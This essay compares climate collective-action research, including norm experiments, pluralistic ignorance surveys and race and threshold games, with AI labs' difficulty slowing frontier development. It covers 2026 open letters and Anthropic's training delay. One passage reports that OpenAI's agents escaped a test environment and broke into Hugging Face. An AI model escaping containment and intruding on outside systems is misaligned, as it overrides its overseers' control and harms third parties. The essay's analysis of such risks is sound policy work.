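*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic gave up a good part of any lead it had. The step was also limited, and Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

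Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against the harshest reading of version 3.0, that the company had given up on restraint. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that acting alone is pointless. Amodei responds to that view by saying the company is "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a lab that sets an example while racing to superintelligence also leads others to copy the racing.

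*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails the same day. Supporting guardrails requires little of a lab, as supporting safety frameworks did in 2023. If a rival also delayed training, that would be the first good evidence that labs follow each other in making sacrifices as well as in publishing safety documents.

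## Social norms and mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think

People and companies deciding whether to hold back look at what others around them are doing. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people believe others in their group do, from injunctive norms, which are what people believe others in their group approve of. The two can conflict, as when an engineer knows that all her colleagues approve of caution but sees them all rush to meet their launch dates.

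Wesley Schultz and colleagues separated the two norms in an experiment in San Marcos, California, published in 2007. They read the electricity meters of about 290 households and gave each one a note comparing its use with the neighbourhood average. Households above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but households below it increased theirs by 0.89. Most of that increase disappeared when the researchers also drew a smiling face on the notes to households below the average. The company Opower later sent similar comparisons to American homes, and in 2011 Hunt Allcott analysed its randomised trials on about 600,000 households. Electricity use fell by 2.0% on average, a small effect, but one measured by meters rather than by what people said they would do.

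Several of the AI safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded measure a company's risk relative to its competitors'. A careful lab that compares itself with careless ones may become less careful. Households that used little energy responded this way when they learned that their neighbours used more, unless the message also included a smiling face to show approval.

### Guessing what other people think

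People can also be wrong about the norm. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. This can sustain itself, because people who think they are alone in their view keep quiet, so others assume they don't hold it.

In 2024 Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. It found that 69% of people worldwide would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. When asked how many of their fellow citizens would do so, people guessed 43% on average, and the average guess was too low in every country. People whose guess was one percentage point higher were 0.46 points more likely to be willing to give. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would add about 12 points to the share of people willing to give. But people also tend to assume that others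 are like themselves, so the willingness may have caused the guess.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans to estimate public opinion on climate change, then compared their guesses with polls from the same year.

| | Actual share of Americans | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | 66% | 43% |
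| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 40% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Supporters of major climate policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but most Americans believed nearly the reverse. Democrats and Republicans both underestimated support, and people judged opinion in their own state no more accurately than opinion nationwide. One possible reason Sparkman and colleagues mention is that beliefs about public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion when policy has not changed. Someone who sees the same policies year after year may infer that nobody wants new ones. An AI researcher who sees colleagues train one model after another could similarly infer that none of them wants to change course.

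Leaders can misjudge what others think, even though judging opinion is part of their job. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) reports six surveys covering the general public in the United States and China, and political and intellectual elites in the United States. People in every group tended to assume that others shared their own views, and most underestimated support for climate action. An executive or official may therefore be as mistaken as anyone else about how much support there would be for a step that requires sacrifices.

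### What happens when researchers correct the mistake

If people hold back because they think they are alone, telling them that others share their view should make them act. Some early results were promising. Mildenberger and Tingley found that Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement with China after learning that nearly all Chinese people believed the world was warming. The Nation (2025) describes an American experiment in which people divided money between themselves and a climate charity. They had guessed that 61% of Americans thought citizens should try to fight climate change. Those who learned that the true figure was 79% gave $16 more each.

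Later experiments have mostly had disappointing results. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026), in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, surveyed 2,801 Germans around the 2021 election and showed half of them a page of real poll results, including that 84% of the public thought the government was doing too little to protect the climate. Two weeks later, those people still had a more accurate idea of public opinion, but their own attitudes and intentions had hardly changed. At first they also thought parliament was more likely to pass climate laws, but that effect had faded by the second survey, according to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little*. Support in Germany was already high, which left little room for it to rise.

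In two other studies, learning what others actually thought made people, if anything, more willing to talk about climate change, but not to give money. Geiger, Koehler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, gave people in 11 countries accurate figures on public belief in climate change. The only sign of an effect was a slightly greater willingness to voice an opinion, which could have been due to chance. Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026), in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, told Americans how many others supported a carbon tax. Those who had guessed too low gave no more to a climate group, and those who had guessed too high gave less, much as the thrifty households in San Marcos had used more electricity. But participants became willing to attend a discussion of climate policy with their peers for a smaller payment.

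Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) write in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* that the evidence on correcting misperceptions is mixed, and that corrections tend to work best where the misperception is large.

### Is it really ignorance about other people?

Kevin Tiede and colleagues have questioned the diagnosis itself. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes their five experiments on more than 5,000 Germans and Americans. In the first, 37% of participants said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they got the chance. Participants were nearly right about how many had said yes, guessing 34%, but greatly overestimated how many had given, guessing 23%.

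Tiede's explanation is that people are bad at estimating shares of any large group. When unsure, they give a middling answer, which is too low for common views and too high for rare acts. A straight line through his two results predicts that people would guess about 45% when the true figure is 69%, close to the 43% that Andre's team found. Two points from a different survey are weak evidence, but the match suggests that the gap may have less to do with climate change than with how people estimate shares. In the last two experiments, people who learned that 68% of others were willing to give became more willing themselves, but they did not donate more.

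The gap between actual and perceived support also depends on how researchers measure it. *Regional variation in social norm nudges* reports a survey of 7,191 people in the European Union. On a five-point scale, average support for the less ambitious of two sets of EU climate goals was 3.83, and the average guess of others' support was 3.68. People knew that others agreed with them but underestimated how strongly. While 28% supported the goals completely, only 9% thought that others did.

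If Tiede is right, staff at an AI company would underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried, as long as most are. They would also overestimate how many would refuse to work on a model or resign, so learning that resignations are rare might discourage anyone who was thinking of leaving.

### How a group can neglect a danger without misjudging anyone

A group can also give a shared problem too little priority even when its members judge each other's views correctly. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, start from American polls in which about 60% of people worry about global warming but only about 35% call it a top priority for the government, compared with roughly 75% for the economy. They attribute the difference to how people become concerned. Anyone can see prices rise, but most people learn from others how serious climate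 change is.

Their model has two equal groups, such as political parties, and two problems that compete for attention. In each group, the share of people concerned about a problem moves gradually towards

(1 − s) × I + s × f(X)

Here I is the problem's true severity, from 0 to 1, s is how much people rely on others to judge it, and X is the share of concerned people they see around them. The function f represents conformity by exaggerating majorities. When somewhat more than half of the people around them are concerned, an even larger share becomes concerned, and when somewhat fewer than half are, the share shrinks.

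Suppose climate change and the economy both have a severity of 0.75, and that s is 0.9 for climate change and 0.4 for the economy. At the start, 55% of one group and 45% of the other are concerned about the climate, and people listen only to their own group. Conformity then increases concern in the first group until nearly everyone shares it, and reduces it in the second until hardly anyone does. People judge the economy mostly from experience, so both groups end up concerned about it.

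The last step compares average concern about the two problems. The chance that society puts the climate first is

1 / (1 + e^((E − C)/0.25))

where C and E are the average levels of concern about the climate and the economy. The table applies these formulas with the simplifying assumption that f ends up at 0 or 1 in each group.

| | Concern in group 1 | Concern in group 2 | Average | Chance of coming before the economy |
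|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | 85% | 85% | – |
| Climate, groups ignore each other | 97.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 21% |
| Climate, people rely less on others (s = 0.6) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Climate, groups also learn from each other | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 62% |

In the second row, a majority is concerned about the climate, yet society will probably put the economy first. Direct experience of the problem helps, and so does enough contact between the groups. Publishing a poll would not help, because nobody has misjudged their own group. Once opinions have hardened, a little contact changes almost nothing, because concern in the doubtful group has to pass a threshold before conformity starts to increase it. If a problem worsens slowly, its priority also lags behind its severity, and the lag grows with s.

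Yoon and Yang chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data. For mild problems the bias reverses, and people who copy one another worry too much. The model also has no experts or leaders, and the paper does not discuss AI.

Even so, AI catastrophe resembles the climate in this model. Nobody has lived through one, so people must rely on others to judge the danger, whereas they can see a rival's product launch or a quarter's revenue for themselves. The model implies that a frightening incident should have more effect than another warning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, who had heard warnings about AI for more than a decade, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for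 safety slowdown* (2026).

### Norms inside the labs

The best clues to the norms inside AI companies are comments staff left when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter. A GitHub user saved 70 of them on the day the letter appeared (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again". Her colleague Ethan Perez described safety teams having to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find "big training wins" and now half wished it were harder (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

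These comments describe a strong descriptive norm of speed, but they don't show that colleagues disapprove of caution. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed the same letter, colleagues probably approve of it. Meta may be different. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The comments about speed all come from people who chose to sign, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else sees.

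Detecting pluralistic ignorance at an AI lab would require asking staff both how worried they are about AI risk and how worried they think their colleagues are. None of the surveys of AI researchers described earlier put both questions to lab staff, so it is unknown whether staff misjudge one another's concern, or in which direction. Staff have given conflicting accounts of how worried their executives are, which hints that some staff are mistaken.

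### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter to tell people where their colleagues stood. The Pentagon was trying to get both companies to accept the terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused. The signatories wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

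The letter had just over 200 signatures on 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, about half of them anonymous, and by 10 March Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900. Outsiders had organised the letter and checked that signatories worked at Google or OpenAI. Signatures would grow rapidly if people had been waiting to find out that others agreed, but also if many hadn't heard of the letter at first. Even 900 people were a small fraction of the workforce, since Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000.

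The signatories' reasoning is sound if each company would refuse as long as it trusted the other to refuse too. But knowing a rival's position doesn't help if a company would rather take the contract its rival turned down. The letter also expressed the views of employees, but executives made the decision. Altman told staff that OpenAI would hold to the same limits as Anthropic, but the company then made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei dismissed OpenAI's approach as "safety theater". Some employees of the two companies later supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

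### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July letter was larger and had much more powerful supporters. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI would soon do AI research by itself and improve faster than people could understand or control.

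Of the signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

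The signatories asked the government for tools that someone might use later, and none of them promised to slow down. The text says only that society "may need the option to buy time", and it cites competitive pressure as the reason no company or country would slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that "they don't want a pause", as quoted in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky retorted that the companies "could just stop."

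The letter's wording was deliberately mild. Mowshowitz thinks it struck the best available balance between making a strong statement and getting people to sign, because they could support preparations without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Nate Soares wanted the letter to ask for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have deterred many signatories.

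### Hidden agreement, a new norm or a cheap act

Some signatories hoped the letter would end a kind of pluralistic ignorance. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs, in China as well as America, see that the others also want to slow down.

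The letter revealed agreement across rival companies, but only on a narrow point. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. A reader who saw only the names might conclude that all three wanted to slow down, and so overestimate support for a slowdown.

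Staff may also have known already that their colleagues agreed. Mowshowitz took the letter as strong evidence of more support than he had expected, but he doesn't work at a lab. Soon after publication, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, by a rough count that used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce. If many others had held back because they thought they were alone, the list should have grown quickly once it was public. By 2 August it had 1,324 names (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*), an increase of 17% in five days. But the letter had circulated privately before it was published, so many willing staff had probably signed already.

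The letter more plausibly strengthened an injunctive norm, meaning a shared sense of what people approve of. After two leading companies had endorsed pacing, their employees could argue for it without seeming disloyal. About 24% of signatories stayed anonymous at launch, compared with about half for the February letter, in which staff pressed their employers to refuse a government demand. This difference is consistent with company approval making people bolder, but the two letters differ in too many other ways to prove it. The descriptive norm, meaning what people actually do, did not change, because the companies went on training models.

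Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* risked little by signing. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so its staff were signing something their employer had already approved. OpenAI also signed a letter, first published four days earlier, that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two positions are compatible, but such models are harder to control later, and signing both letters shows how little a signature commits a company to. In November 2023, by contrast, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and within days it did. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was probably harder at Meta, given Zuckerberg's views, and only 62 people there had signed by the end of the first day.

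Signing a letter is easy, but the people who sign can still be sincere. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list meant it, and that critics may look for hidden motives because they find the signers' sincerity disturbing. In the climate experiments, people who learned that others agreed with them became a little more willing to talk but seldom gave more, which suggests that O'Callahan could be right and the letter could still change little. The organizers of a future letter could test for pluralistic ignorance at almost no expense by asking each signer to guess what share of their colleagues would also sign.

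## Competition, money and the cost of acting first

Diffusion of responsibility, low efficacy and misread norms all concern what people feel or believe. Competition is a rival explanation that doesn't depend on any of them. A lab that slows down may lose customers, staff and investors to labs that don't, so almost anyone in charge of one would keep building, however worried they were.

### The same dispute in climate research

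In *Beyond the ABC* (2010), the sociologist Elizabeth Shove criticised British climate policy for relying on a model she called ABC, for attitude, behaviour and choice. In that model, people's attitudes drive the behaviour they choose, so a government that wants greener behaviour should try to change attitudes. Her *Submission to the House of Lords Science and Technology Select Committee* (2010) argues that people don't really choose much of what they do. A daily shower, for example, depends on running hot water, shared ideas about cleanliness and a routine with room for it.

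Shove's example of a better policy was Japan's "Cool Biz" programme of 2005. The government stopped heating or cooling its own buildings between 20 and 28°C, got department stores and clothing makers to promote light summer clothes, and used ministers as fashion models. Office workers could then go without jackets and ties even if they cared no more about the climate than before. She says the programme had a significant effect but gives no figure for the energy it saved.

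Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues disagreed with Shove in 2011, and the two sides argued over whether anyone could combine their approaches. In *Multiple models to inform climate change policy*, Wilson and Chatterton took a pragmatic view and suggested that officials who had to cut emissions soon use more than one model.

Chater and Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists, spent years on individual remedies before they reached a view close to Shove's. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they call the focus on individuals the "i-frame" and the focus on rules, norms and institutions the "s-frame". They now think their field relied far too much on the i-frame. They cite 126 trials by two American "nudge units", which test small changes such as rewording a letter. The trials covered 23 million people, and the nudges had an average effect of 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in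 academic journals.

Individual remedies can also distract from larger ones. In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and in 2004 nearly 300,000 people used its calculator to work out theirs. In experiments by Loewenstein and two colleagues, people who heard about a possible green energy nudge became less supportive of a carbon tax. Their support rose when they learned how little the nudge would achieve.

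Chater and Loewenstein's best argument is about obesity. Obesity rates vary greatly between countries and decades, but there is no evidence that people's weakness for immediate pleasure, which psychologists often blame for obesity, varies with them. If that weakness is constant, it can't explain the differences. Similarly, if Sam Altman's view of the danger stayed the same, it can't explain why he turned against licensing, but OpenAI's growing stake could.

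Chater and Loewenstein think executives resist regulation because the system they work in virtually requires them to promote their companies' interests, whatever they personally think, and not because they are greedy. Leaders of frontier labs describe their own position in much the same way. Their account calls for some caution because an AI company benefits from blaming the race, much as BP benefited from blaming individuals. Companies also lobby over the rules they work under, so they are partly responsible for their incentives.

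### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for each lab, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI labs, A and B, each chooses whether to race or slow down, and higher scores represent better outcomes. If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down. Trust doesn't solve this, because a lab that was certain its rival would slow down would still do better by racing.

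Swapping the 3s and 4s makes each lab prefer slowing down together to winning alone. A lab should still race if its rival races, but it now does better to slow down if its rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the chance that B slows down, A's expected payoff is 4p if it slows down and 3p + (1 − p) if it races, so it should slow down when p is more than one half.

Labs in an assurance game need only a reliable way to check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would cheat even if it could see the other complying, so an agreement also needs penalties, though the threat of resuming the race later can sometimes serve as one.

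Axios calls the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis say they would support a slowdown if everyone verifiably joined, which describes an assurance game, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. A lab is in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects a lone winner to become rich and survive, but not if it thinks the winner would probably lose control of its AI. Public statements can't show which of these a lab expects, because a lab that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to slow down.

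### A race in which everyone understands the danger

Safety is all or nothing in the table, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which teams decide how much of it to give up. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

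A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, because a winner can expect s and a loser s(1 − e). But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

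se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 3, each team chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. With only two teams, both choose complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners on safety.

The table uses the model's formulas with µ set to 3, so differences in skill can matter up to three times as much as dropping every precaution.

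| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 15% | 50% | 17% |
| Everybody's capability | 30% | 54% | 33% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know more about one another's capabilities. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A team that cannot see a rival close behind doesn't know when it needs to cut corners. Frontier labs publish benchmark results and can try one another's products as soon as they come out, so their situation is closer to the case where capabilities are public than to the case where they are hidden.

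There are exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. When µ and e are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

The model leaves out laws, customers who want safe products, and safety research that also improves the product. It also assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything. But it shows that incentives could explain why concern fails to change behavior. Every team in the model understands the danger, considers disaster the worst possible result and reasons without error, yet together they still run up to a 54% risk of disaster.

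However, one of the model's main inputs, enmity (e), measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, and people can be wrong about that. Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic, who by his account trusted nobody else to act responsibly, had high enmity in this sense. In the model, halving e removes the risk altogether when there are five teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

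### What people do when real money is at stake

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a 2008 experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues modeled the climate problem as a game for groups of six. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, and the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

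A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 at the middle risk and €36 at the lowest. Reaching the target therefore left players clearly better off only at the highest risk, and even then only about half the groups managed it. Most groups missed the target by a small margin, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, so they gave up much of their money and still faced the loss. The payoffs can't explain the failures at 90%, since success would have left everyone better off, but players also had to trust five other people to keep paying.

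*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten, could pay to avoid a shared loss after negotiating. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200 and that a computerised wheel would pick it after they paid. In two of the four versions, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. Before paying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

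| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average pledge per student | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down in groups of students who did not know at what point disaster would begin, even though they proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not harm cooperation.

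The prices explain why. If the group needs 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 135, the last student can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. Nobody gains by holding back, so this is a kind of assurance game. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each €1 chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05 but still ends up €0.80 worse off. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so this game is a prisoner's dilemma.

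Barrett and Dannenberg found in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, that groups could cope with a little uncertainty about the threshold, but that their behaviour changed sharply once the uncertainty passed a certain size. Even a very uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

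### Disputed thresholds in AI

Frontier labs' safety frameworks also depend on thresholds, but nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. Anthropic could not show whether its models had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, and it has revised its threshold for automated AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks some models could be able to improve themselves within two years. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the analyst Holger Mueller calls that risk only theoretical.

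If Barrett and Dannenberg's result applies to AI, more vivid descriptions of a catastrophe won't increase cooperation among labs that already agree it would be terrible. Finding out where the danger begins would help more. The comparison is loose because AI may have several thresholds or none, while the students at least knew that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) gives AI as one example of a collective-risk dilemma. In its computer model, players can pay to learn the threshold for group success. Groups succeed more often when this information is cheap and fail more often when it is expensive. When buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation starts at lower levels of risk.

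This is consistent with the race model, in which information is dangerous, because the two involve different kinds of information. Labs need to know where the danger lies, but they may race harder if they know how close their rivals are. Unfortunately, a published safety test often reveals both, because a lab that reports that its model is near a threshold also shows how capable the model is.

### Revenue, commitments and the stock market

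Anthropic has to keep growing to meet its spending commitments. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Its growth had slowed from about 144% a quarter to 47%.

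Many people outside the labs also depend on that growth. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI and that a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A government that ordered a slowdown could cost its voters some of their savings, so officials also have a reason to hesitate.

This pressure is real, but the labs helped create it. Anthropic chose to commit to spending $895 billion, and each new contract makes a later pause more expensive. Some restraint is still possible under this pressure. Four weeks after the filing that disclosed these figures, Anthropic announced its six-week delay in training.

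### The argument about China

American labs and policymakers also fear that if the United States slowed down alone, China would take the lead. Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. If that continues, Chinese developers could overtake American labs during a long pause.

Some people inside the labs think this fear is dangerous. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. In the race model, e is 1 for a government that considers a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster. Olle Häggström objects that Chinese leaders are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world, which is an argument for a lower e.

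People also often use the argument to justify more than it supports. It is a reason not to stop alone for long, but a country with a lead of several months could delay for a few weeks and stay ahead. Nor does the argument justify refusing an agreement that includes China, where at least one chief executive, Peng Zhang of Z.ai, has signed a call to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

Verification is a harder problem because, as Anthropic concedes, a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that a global pause would be practically impossible because the stakes are too high for any superpower to stop willingly. He may be right about a complete halt, but the superpowers agreed to limit nuclear weapons, which were also very important to their security.

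### Two chief rivals talk about slowing down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way for AI developers to slow down together. In a blog post, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that Claude, the company's AI model, now produced more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industry-wide pause, but Clark and Favaro asked only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Quartz more accurately described the proposal as a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down together.

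The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause made people suspicious. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and that same week it filed for a stock market listing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted how close together the events were. Enderle thought Anthropic was advertising its technology to investors. Mueller pointed out that a freeze would help it keep its lead in sales to businesses.

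Mueller's point is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the proposal was insincere. In both two-lab games, each lab does better if both slow down than if both race, so a lab would ask for a joint slowdown whether it was selfish or frightened. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment behaved similarly when the threshold was uncertain. They proposed ambitious targets and then bought about half the chips they had pledged.

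Altman made similar remarks in late July, around the time of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. He told reporters he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", which he thought was in everyone's interest. On a podcast he said slowing down might give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. He also said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI evidently could pause for a while without waiting for Anthropic, at least after an embarrassing incident had given it more reason to do so.

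### What incentives leave unexplained

Chater and Loewenstein's argument about obesity also works against the incentive explanation. If all the labs face competition, competition can't by itself explain why they behave so differently. For example, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave up its Pentagon contract, while OpenAI did neither.

Some of these differences may still have commercial reasons. Businesses buy much of what Anthropic sells, and they may pay extra for a supplier with a reputation for caution. But if they do, caution isn't always a competitive disadvantage, and other labs could have sought the same reputation.

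Competition also doesn't easily explain why companies neglect easy precautions. When the threshold was uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg's theory predicted that no student would buy any chips. About 30% bought none, but slightly more bought exactly ten, the number they could get for €1. Six of the 16 Seoul signatories still had not published a safety framework ten months after the deadline. Publishing one exposes a company to criticism and, in California, to fines, but most of their competitors had accepted those risks.

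Excuses may account for part of the difference, because they can change what people do even when the payoffs stay the same. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people to play a five-round game in small groups. In each round, players received ten tokens and had to contribute an average of six each to prevent a flood. If they failed, they had an 80% chance of losing the tokens they had kept. Players whose AI assistant urged them to contribute more did so, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. An assistant that gave other players excuses for contributing less lowered contributions by more than the first assistant had raised them, and its effect lasted much longer. Bonuses were at most $2.50, so the experiment is only weak evidence about executives with billions at stake.

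## What the climate findings predict for AI, and how the predictions have fared

Climate change and AI risk pose much the same problem. A company that burns coal or trains a stronger model keeps most of the profit and shares the danger with everybody else. Much of the damage may come later, and nobody knows how bad it will be.

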